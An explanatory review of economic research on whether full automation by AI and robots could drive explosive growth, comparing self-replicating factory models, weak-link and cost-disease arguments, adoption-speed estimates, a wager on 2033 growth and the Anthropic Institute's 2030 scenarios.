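Suppose the autonomous sector doubles every year by itself and investors also divert 13 percent of GDP to it each year, roughly what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing. The sector's capital is worth 13 percent of annual GDP after one year, 39 percent after two, 91 percent after three, 195 percent after four and 403 percent after five. If the rest of the economy has capital worth two and a half years of output, the autonomous sector overtakes it during the fifth year.

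Cutting the diverted share to 0.1 percent of GDP delays this only until the twelfth year, because each tenfold cut requires a little more than three extra doublings. A small group of investors or a small country could therefore start the process. Once the sector is large, the original sum hardly matters, and the whole economy grows at close to the sector's rate.

This model assumes that money can buy whatever the new sector needs, but in the early years there might not be enough machine tools at any price. Binder's more detailed version divides the economy into 71 industries, each of which can produce only as much as its existing equipment allows. Electricity is among the slowest to expand because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. It doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within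 a few years.

The boom would at first make life harder for other businesses. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise. A restaurant that wanted a new kitchen would compete with robot factories for builders. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during this period than do now.

### The stages of an industrial explosion

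Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts the build-up differently, with AI directing manual workers before robots are good enough to replace them. The AI watches a builder through a phone camera, gives advice during the job and coordinates the whole site. Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI also move into manual work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work doubles physical output, better management triples it and the extra workers double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold.

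That estimate looks high. The best firms get part of their advantage from hiring the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of that advantage twice. In US productivity statistics, a plant near the top of a typical manufacturing industry makes only about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Some of that gap comes from location and pricing, which AI couldn't copy.

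The next stage is fully autonomous robot factories. To estimate how fast these could reproduce themselves, Davidson and Hadshar start with US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its buildings and equipment. That suggests factories could reproduce their own value in about two years. Running them day and night under better management might cut that to a year or less.

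The other method starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does the work of six people earning $40,000 each. It earns back its price in five months. But that price is based on the maker using an existing factory, and doubling the number of robots soon requires new factories. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

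They settle on a doubling time of about a year in the main text but "a few years" in the appendix, and they call the piece a rough research note. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that robots could multiply faster than such payback calculations suggest. If a robot earned back its cost in months, outside investors would fund more of them, so growth wouldn't be limited to what existing robots earn. At first the only limit would be how fast factories could build them. Outside investment would help most while the robot industry is small, because little outside money is left once the industry makes up most of the economy.

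Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles one to five times, and halving the cost of a robot doubles the rate at which robots can multiply. In the last stage, which they call nanotechnology, very small machines build almost anything. They suggest days or weeks as the shortest doubling time, because small things reproduce quickly and fruit fly populations can double in days. Fruit flies show that such speeds are physically possible, but they can't build large equipment such as cranes, and nobody has designed a small machine that could.

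### How much weight the estimate can bear

Binder calls his figure conservative because it assumes 2017 technology, but it is less conservative in other respects. Official statistics give capital for only about 70 broad industries, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assigns each of the 398 narrower ones the average for its group. These averages can hide a product whose output is unusually hard to expand. The machines that print the most advanced chips are a likely example. The calculation also counts buildings and equipment as capital but omits the know-how that specialised suppliers have built up over decades. Finally, it assumes that 2017 costs per unit still apply when machinery takes 16 times its present share of output.

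The case also depends on AI being able to run any physical process. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later similar equipment underwater and in surgery, so a machine with a skilled controller can do skilled work. He admits, though, that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. The examples therefore show that such work is possible, but are much weaker evidence that it is cheap. High costs alone wouldn't defeat the argument, because growth stays above 30 percent even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects. Tasks that robots couldn't do at any price would be a more serious problem.

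Binder replies that displaced workers could do those tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have mastered the remaining tasks by then. This reply works if most people could learn the remaining tasks quickly, but less well if the tasks belong to a few skilled trades, where training a worker takes about as long as the twentyfold expansion.

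A maximum rate is also different from a rate that anyone would choose. Economists often describe the choice between consuming now and investing for later with the formula

growth = (r − ρ) ÷ η

Here, r is the maximum growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. If η is 2 and people barely discount the future, the economy invests half its output and grows at half the maximum rate.

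This brings the estimates much closer to the 30 percent threshold. Binder's doubling time of 20 months is about twice what he gets before allowing for building delays and scarcer resources. With those allowances, and equipment running day and night, reinvesting half of output gives growth of about 34 percent a year. His own illustration, which makes somewhat different assumptions about saving, gives 38 percent. That falls to 26 percent, which would not count as explosive, if factories use their equipment only as much as they do today.

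Binder thinks competition would keep investment high. Suppose two countries of equal size have economies that could each grow at a continuous rate of up to 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much after two years and could use the extra output to build weapons. This is a good reason to expect rivals to invest more than the formula implies, but a weaker reason to expect them to invest near the maximum, since governments that let living standards stagnate for the sake of heavy industry would have to answer to their citizens or suppress them.

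*The AI Industrial Explosion* concludes that forecasts of slow growth amount to predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this is a claim about technology rather than economics. But how much to reinvest is an economic and political decision, and by Binder's own figures it can halve the growth rate. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables make it hard to argue that factories are physically unable to multiply this fast once they need no workers, but they don't show whether AI will get that far or whether the factories' owners would want so many more of them.

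## The case that tasks machines cannot do hold growth back

Binder's factories multiply so fast because they need no workers. Many economists doubt that machines will do everything any time soon, and expect the tasks left to people to hold growth back. They call a task a weak link if production can't do without it and it improves slowly, because it then limits total output however productive everything else becomes. Michael Kremer turned the idea into a theory of economic development in 1993. According to Conversable Economist, he was thinking partly of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle.

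A single job can also depend on tasks that machines cannot do. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid today than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them because software would soon read scans better. Charles Jones points out that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating three-quarters of a job can raise the pay for the remaining quarter.

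### Cost disease and automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, builds on a pattern the economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s. (Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report, and Charles Jones wrote *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.) Industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while many services with slower productivity growth take up more of it. When machines make food cheaper, people eat only a little more and spend most of the savings on other things. Economists call the rise in the slow industries' prices and share of spending "cost disease". Overall growth then depends less on the industries that improve fastest and more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

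In the chapter's model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. This raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, but the falling price of what machines make lowers it. In one example, the two effects eventually balance, with about a third of income going to capital and two-thirds to workers, even as the human share of tasks falls towards zero. Output then grows at a steady rate, which is one possible explanation for why growth has stayed at 2 percent through a century and a half of automation.

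The steady growth depends on humans always having some tasks left to do. In The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a pair of reviews of the chapter, Philip Trammell notes that output in this model would always become infinite in finite time if machines did every task in both production and research. He thought this could have been the chapter's headline result. The other reviewer, Seth Benzell, objected that the model keeps the saving rate constant. In Benzell's own work, automation moves income from young people who save to old people who spend, which can leave later generations poorer.

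### Why unlimited output of some tasks isn't enough

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. (This Jones is Charles.) They combine the outputs of all tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

This looks forbidding, but at σ = 0.5 it reduces to the same kind of sum as the earlier two-task formula:

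1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

Each task adds a term to the right side of the equation, and larger terms mean lower total output. A task's term shrinks as the economy does more of that task. Unlimited output of one task brings its term to zero but leaves the others unchanged. If every task except one became unlimited, total output would equal the output of that last task. The same holds for any σ below 1. If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and unlimited output of any one of them makes total output unlimited.

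The formula also shows how much a country would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. In competitive markets, a task's share of the total drag equals its share of total costs. Suppose the tasks in question account for a share s of costs. Removing their drag leaves 1 − s of the original total. At σ = 0.5, output is 1 divided by the drag, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). For other values of σ below 1 the answer needs an exponent:

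gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows output after such a change, as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2 percent richer. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti then suppose that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely at a computer. If machines did all of that work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by about 18 percent at their preferred σ of 0.3 (the formula gives 19 percent). Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, as Conversable Economist reports it, also arrives at 19 percent, but it assumes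 that mental work accounts for half of all inputs and that σ is 0.2.

### Seventy years of automation

To measure how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. For each industry, the tool listed at least a hundred tasks that had been essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do. It then estimated, roughly decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each task. By these estimates, the average for US private business rose from 33 percent of tasks in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over a little under 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

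Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official figures on output, capital and labour, which for private business run from 1950 to 2023. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year over that time. They split this growth into a part that would have happened without machines outpacing people, and a part that comes from machines improving faster:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

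With their numbers, this is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The low figure for people is less surprising because the official data already allow for longer schooling. A graduate today is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate was in 1950.

In this account, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm makes the switch when the machine has just become as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving in a way the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950. Machines would have become very good at a third of tasks, but those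 tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further would hardly have mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 percent.

Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on ChatGPT, and in a January 2026 draft they called their use of it the "key 'weak link'". If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people would shrink to 0.1, leaving almost no case that automation drove growth. The choice of σ matters less, since the lost growth is 57 percent even when σ is 0.1. Jones and Tonetti also assume perfect competition, so that income going to capital measures what machines contribute. In his review of the earlier chapter, Benzell argues that much of the recent rise in capital's share is a rise in profits.

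If the accounting is roughly right, even great progress at tasks that machines already do adds little to growth, which weakens the case that ever better software will cause a growth explosion. But it also implies that extending machines to new tasks adds a great deal, and AI might take on new tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti next use the model to look ahead. In this exercise, part of output funds research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run this feedback loop at two speeds.

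If automation continues at the pace of the past 70 years, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Whether machines eventually do every task or people permanently keep 3 percent of them makes no visible difference for the next 75 years. After that, full automation makes growth explode, while keeping 3 percent of tasks human brings it down towards half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve.

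In the faster run, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Jones's slides from May 2026 show a later version in which growth rises faster still, reaching 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post, dates that figure to 2040.

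The faster run starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. The economy is not on this path, so the run's durations are more useful than its dates. Once machines everywhere began to improve like computers, growth would take about 20 years to reach 10 percent and nearly 40 to explode. On that timing, even this extreme case rules out 30 percent growth in the early 2030s but allows it later in the century.

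Jones and Tonetti also give a rough test of whether the loop between automation and research eventually makes growth explode:

strength of the loop = (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

Growth explodes if this number is above 1. With human improvement of 0.5 percent, output growth of 3 percent and σ at 0.3, the number is about 1 if machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and about 2 if they take over 4 percent, as in the computer industry. The historical pace is 1.7 percent, which is almost exactly at the threshold. At that pace, raising σ to 0.5 with everything else unchanged would bring the number to 1.3, well above the threshold, though the explosion could still be a very long way off.

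*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth. How much weak links constrain growth depends on how badly a shortage of one task hurts the rest of production, which σ measures, and on how long such shortages last. These two factors need different evidence.

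### The evidence on σ

Nobody has measured σ across all the tasks in an economy. Economists have instead estimated how readily firms swap capital for labour when wages rise. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of this research that favours 0.3, and two recent studies that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on σ. When wages rise, a firm can do less of the tasks that need people, and it can also hand some of those tasks to machines. The estimates include both responses, but σ covers only the first. By this reasoning, the 0.6 used in GATE and Davidson's two-thirds look high.

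Other evidence comes from computers. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much of it that its share of income soared. The share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent. Computers also took on many new tasks in those years, which should have pushed the share up, so the fall is fairly strong evidence that computing was a poor substitute for other inputs.

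It is weaker evidence about AI, because for most of that period people used computers as tools, such as spreadsheets that helped accountants without replacing them. A system that learned whole jobs could attract a growing share of spending, and a lasting rise in computing's share of income would be a sign that this had started. The model's list of tasks is also fixed, although Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing an old task. If electricians became the scarcest workers in an economy where factories cost almost nothing, builders would have a strong incentive to buy houses in finished modules that needed little wiring on site. Over a decade or two, such changes could make σ higher than it looks from one year to the next.

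### If machines did 95 percent of tasks

The 18 percent gain from automating mental work assumes that nothing else changes, so the office workers whose work machines now do for free do nothing at all. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain would be about 48 percent at σ = 0.3.

A more extreme example, with made-up numbers, shows how much this matters. Imagine an economy in which people do everything, with the same number of workers on each task. Machines then take over 95 percent of tasks and do them in unlimited quantities. If the displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 20^(0.3/0.7), or 3.6, as in the bottom row of the table. That equals about five years of growth at 30 percent. If they all move, each remaining task gets 20 times as many workers, and output rises another 20-fold, to 72 times its starting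 level, which equals about 16 years of growth at 30 percent. Jones and Tonetti include this movement of workers in their full model, but leave it out of the quick calculations that people tend to quote.

Binder's 20-fold figure, for an economy where people still do one task in 20, corresponds to σ = 0, where nothing can make up for a missing task. Even then, output could grow 30 percent a year for 11 years before reaching the limit. Weak links of any strength limit output as long as some essential tasks stay human, but that limit can be very high.

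The growth rate while machines are taking over tasks depends on how long the process lasts. If machines took over 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, they would reach 95 percent in about 150 years, and the same 72-fold rise would average just under 3 percent a year. For 30 percent growth, they would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year. That is roughly four times the pace Jones and Tonetti found in the computer industry and about ten times the pace in business as a whole.

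The same objection applies to the 72-fold figure as to Binder's, since displaced workers might need years to learn the remaining tasks. Until they learned them, the gain would be much closer to 3.6-fold.

### Whether the last tasks would stay human

Some human tasks might never limit growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential to unhindered growth. As the rest of the economy expands, either people and machines do ever more of this work or the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit. All other work is supplementary. For example, a country could presumably grow indefinitely with no more string quartets than it has today.

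Restrepo uses this distinction to argue that bottlenecks are temporary. Suppose a machine could do a bottleneck task, but only with an enormous amount of computing. As the economy grows, the task becomes more valuable and computing more plentiful, so using the machine eventually becomes worthwhile. Restrepo concludes that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work and leaves people with, at most, some supplementary work. Output then grows in line with computing power. Wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and the labour share falls towards zero. In a published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call these predictions striking.

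*Data-Driven Automation* reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. In its model, machines learn from data. When tasks are poor substitutes (low σ), a shortage in one task does more harm, but ending it is also more profitable, so investment flows to the tasks where data is scarce. Machines therefore improve at the next task to be automated about as fast as at the tasks they already do, and automation keeps spreading quickly enough to outweigh cost disease.

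Neither argument provides a date, and Restrepo's assumes that enough computing can do any job. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, relaxes that assumption. Moravec's paradox is that machines often find it hard to do work people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, but easy to do work people find hard, such as chess and algebra. Bara's example has one mental task and one physical task, and the physical one needs ten million times as much computing to replace an hour of human work. If computing power grows by 22 percent a year, machines take over the mental task after about 12 years and the physical one after about 92. In between, workers keep half of all income. If no amount of computing could do the physical task, they would keep that share forever.

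The 80-year delay comes mostly from the ten-million-fold gap, which is at the top of the range that Bara's figures suggest. Each tenfold cut in the gap would bring the physical task forward by 11 to 12 years. If computing instead doubled every year, machines would take over the physical task after 27 years, even with the full gap. The example is more useful for showing that a long interval between office automation and robot automation is possible than for estimating its length.

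Jones and Tonetti name five tasks that seem likely to need people for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that once people no longer do any of the tasks that limit growth, σ hardly matters, and energy and other constraints limit growth instead. The disagreement with Jones is then almost entirely about when general-purpose robots will arrive.

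The evidence on how soon machines could do physical work is mixed. Binder points to machines that can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating them remotely. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots*, a think-tank memo, describes robotics as developing more gradually than chatbots, despite considerable recent investment. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on the rapid rise in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that this trend will carry over from computer work to physical work. That is a large assumption, because some physical work is much harder than folding a shirt. Tracing an electrical fault behind an old wall, for example, is different on every job, and a mistake can start a fire.

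Checking work could be harder to automate than doing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* argues that human verification is the weak link, so that even if AI carries out 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that is essential human oversight prevents runaway growth. This limits output less than it seems to, because if everyone freed from other work could become a checker, output could rise a hundredfold before oversight ran short, even with σ at zero. The argument is stronger where only a few specialists can judge the work, since training a hundred times as many structural engineers, for example, would take a generation.

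Of the five tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, only the electrician's and perhaps the negotiator's would matter to Binder's machine sector. Shortages of the other three would hold down people's living standards without slowing that sector.

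## The case that growth stays below 10 percent through the 2030s

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Benjamin Moll and the economist Alex Imas call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100. They expect this slower growth even though they think AI's abilities are already exploding, and they show that a textbook growth model produces a growth explosion once machines replace workers. Moll took the slow-growth side of the $240,000 bet, and Patel introduces Imas as director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind.

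### Thinking in levels

Moll and Imas advise people to decide first how rich they expect the country to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich by 2041 takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year.

| Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Growth per year | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4 |
| 4.2 | 10% | 17 |
| 10 | 16.6% | 100 |
| 51 | 30% | 2,620 |

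The exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible, which comes from living in slow-growing economies. The 13 economies that averaged at least 7 percent growth a year for 25 years all increased their output more than fivefold. Most people would probably have thought a fivefold rise implausible beforehand, even for countries catching up with richer ones.

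A moderate average is also consistent with a late acceleration. If output quadruples in 15 years, growth averages 9.7 percent a year. But if growth is only 2 percent a year for the first ten years, it has to average 27 percent over the last five. Someone could therefore accept a fairly modest figure for 2041 and still expect nearly explosive growth by then.

### Five assumptions

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they say must all hold for growth to reach double digits:

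1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and don't shift their money to messy jobs, scarce materials or services they want from a person.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

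The five assumptions aren't independent, because an AI able to automate the whole economy could probably automate research too. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent is therefore likely to make fast growth look less probable than it is. If each had a 70 percent chance of holding, for example, this method would give only a 17 percent chance that all five hold.

The five are probably not all necessary, either. Binder's factories double about every year without any new inventions beyond the AI and robots. The most extreme Anthropic Institute scenario, described below, reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster research. Explosive technological progress would speed up growth, but growth could reach double digits without it.

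The cyberattack assumption matters only if the damage is enormous. US output is more than $30 trillion a year, so cyberattacks would have to destroy over $300 billion more output each year than the year before to take one percentage point off growth. The case therefore depends mostly on how fast work is automated and on spending shifting to whatever machines can't yet make.

Moll and Imas also suggest that people in AI may expect such fast growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy, believe what suits them, or are swayed by elegant mathematics. The first explanation is plausible, since programmers have seen their work change far more than plumbers have. But economists have spent their careers in an economy growing at 2 percent, and could be expecting too little growth because they extrapolate from that.

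### The bet

Moll has bet on this outcome, but Imas isn't part of the bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out three separate wagers. Moll could lose $40,000 to William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho could lose $100,000 to each of Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. The two sides agreed to count only humans when measuring output per person, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

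At four-to-one odds, Moll and Ho profit on average if the chance of a 15 percent jump in US output per person by the end of 2033 is below 20 percent. Since they are willing to bet, they presumably think the chance is below 20 percent, and perhaps much lower. The other side's estimate could be well above 20 percent, because their winnings would be worth less to them if the jump had made them much richer.

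The bet tests only part of the argument. If US output per person grew by 12 percent a year from 2028, Moll would win the bet even though his claim about double-digit growth would be wrong. The bet also ends in 2033, but the period his claim covers ends sometime between 2036 and 2041.

### Acemoglu's cost-saving formula

The lowest growth forecasts come from a much simpler calculation, which Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. It rests on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. If flour makes up 30 percent of a bakery's costs and gets 10 percent cheaper, the bakery saves 3 percent. Hulten showed that small savings add up in the same way across a whole economy. Applied to AI, this gives

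productivity gain = share of tasks affected × share of those worth automating × saving per task × labour's share of costs

The formula includes the last factor because AI saves labour, which is only part of total costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used in the same formula later that year.

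| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Multiplying Acemoglu's numbers, 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, gives 0.0066, or a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over a decade. Aghion and Bunel's inputs are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as large, so their estimate is about ten times as big. None of these differences is unreasonable, so forecasts of this kind leave a wide range of possible gains. Normal US productivity growth is 1 to 1.5 percent a year, according to Liang's Chinese essay on AI and growth, *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (2026). Acemoglu's estimate adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to that, and Aghion and Bunel's adds 0.68.

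Progress since 2024 has made Acemoglu's first input look too low. Korinek and colleagues use a measure of the share of each occupation's work that involves tasks for which people already use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The average across the US economy was 14 percent in late 2025, even though the measure gives half weight to use that only assists a person. That is most of the way to the 20 percent that Acemoglu expected AI to affect at all, and it counts only one company's product. His figure of 23 percent for tasks worth automating also looks dated, because it came from research on image recognition, before AI systems could do long office tasks on their own.

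Acemoglu's figure of 27 percent for the cost saving per task has held up better. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest that AI saves about 26 to 36 percent. An estimate based on conversations with Claude implies a saving of about 80 percent, but it is less clear how much of that firms obtain.

Actual use of AI is still low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, people used AI about 10 percent of the time on the tasks it affects. Those tasks made up 14 percent of all work, so AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work, less than a third of the 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. The definitions don't match exactly, but AI's capabilities seem to have exceeded his assumptions long before firms use it as much as he forecast.

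The formula also limits how much growth it can predict. If AI could do every task at no cost, and labour made up 60 percent of costs, the formula would give a productivity gain of 60 percent, or 4.8 percent a year over ten years. It counts one round of savings and leaves out the reinvestment that drives explosive growth in other models, so it could not have predicted explosive growth whatever numbers Acemoglu chose. The formula is a reasonable way to estimate the early effects of a useful tool, but its low results are not evidence about the effects of full automation.

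### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The model of Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, starts from the same multiplication and adds investment, wages and unemployment. It treats each instance of a task separately, so a law firm might review one contract with AI and the next without it. When the firm uses AI, the AI either helps a worker with the review or does it alone.

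In the model, AI can affect only cognitive occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 percent of workers. It cannot affect other jobs, such as building, cooking and driving. This division is coarse, since nurses and teachers count as cognitive workers even though much of their work is physical or personal.

The three scenarios for 2030 differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how far it replaces them.

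| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
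| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +34% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all the work in the economy by 2030, or about half of today's cognitive work. The savings alone raise productivity by 13 percent. GDP rises by much more because automation makes capital more profitable, so investors build more of it. By 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

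That much investment is hard to believe. Capital in the model is normally worth about three and a half years of output, so a stock 56 percent larger requires extra investment of about two years' GDP. That is roughly $66 trillion between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, based on the GDP figures in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the scenarios. Even the substantial scenario requires about $16 trillion. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is easy to obtain, on the grounds that investors around the world pay for computing and builders can finish data centres in a year or two. When they make capital harder to obtain, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent, and even that requires extra investment of more than a year's GDP. Growth of 15 percent by 2030 therefore looks out of reach even if AI improves as fast as the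 scenario assumes.

Workers who lose cognitive jobs have to look for noncognitive ones, and few find the switch easy. Of the unemployed managers and professionals who find a job, only 10 percent find it outside the cognitive occupations. The model also assumes that employers lower cognitive pay gradually. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed by 2030, and the rest earn slightly less than in 2026. Electricians and cooks earn a third more than they would have without AI, because their work has become relatively scarce. Total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital.

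Whether cognitive workers mostly lose pay or lose jobs depends on how fast wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, these workers' pay would fall 42 percent below what it would have been without AI, and their unemployment rate would stay under 3 percent. If wages hardly moved, their unemployment rate would reach 24 percent.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

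### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is robots, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also leaves out most of the feedback from research to automation. Research makes people more productive in the model but never enables machines to take over new tasks, so the feedback loop in Jones and Tonetti's simulations cannot start. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, and Anthropic reports that more than one outside reviewer thought so too. Other reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, or thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data.

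The model gives only weak support to Moll and Imas, who cite it because only its extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. Korinek and colleagues give the scenarios no probabilities, and the model stops at the start of the 2030s, the decade in dispute. In the substantial scenario, AI does only 12 percent of all work by 2030, and its abilities and use are still rising steeply.

Extending the substantial scenario's curves to 2035 gives a rough estimate of average growth a little over 8 percent a year from 2030 to 2035, with a peak just above 9 percent, assuming that displaced workers find new jobs. Growth would stay narrowly below 10 percent, but well above the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas suggest. Robots or faster research could push it past 10 percent, while a shortage of capital or slower adoption would hold it down.

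### Why new technology spreads slowly

In the extreme scenario, almost all of the 32 percent gain comes between 2026 and 2030. If adoption took 20 years, the same gain would add only 1.4 percentage points a year to growth.

Past technologies often took longer than that. In *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* (2024), Will Rinehart gives several examples. Electricity began to spread in the 1890s, overtook steam power around 1920 and finished replacing it in the 1940s. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt started using tractors in the 1920s, but tractors took another 20 years to become common in the Corn Belt. Automatic telephone exchanges took nearly a century to replace switchboard operators.

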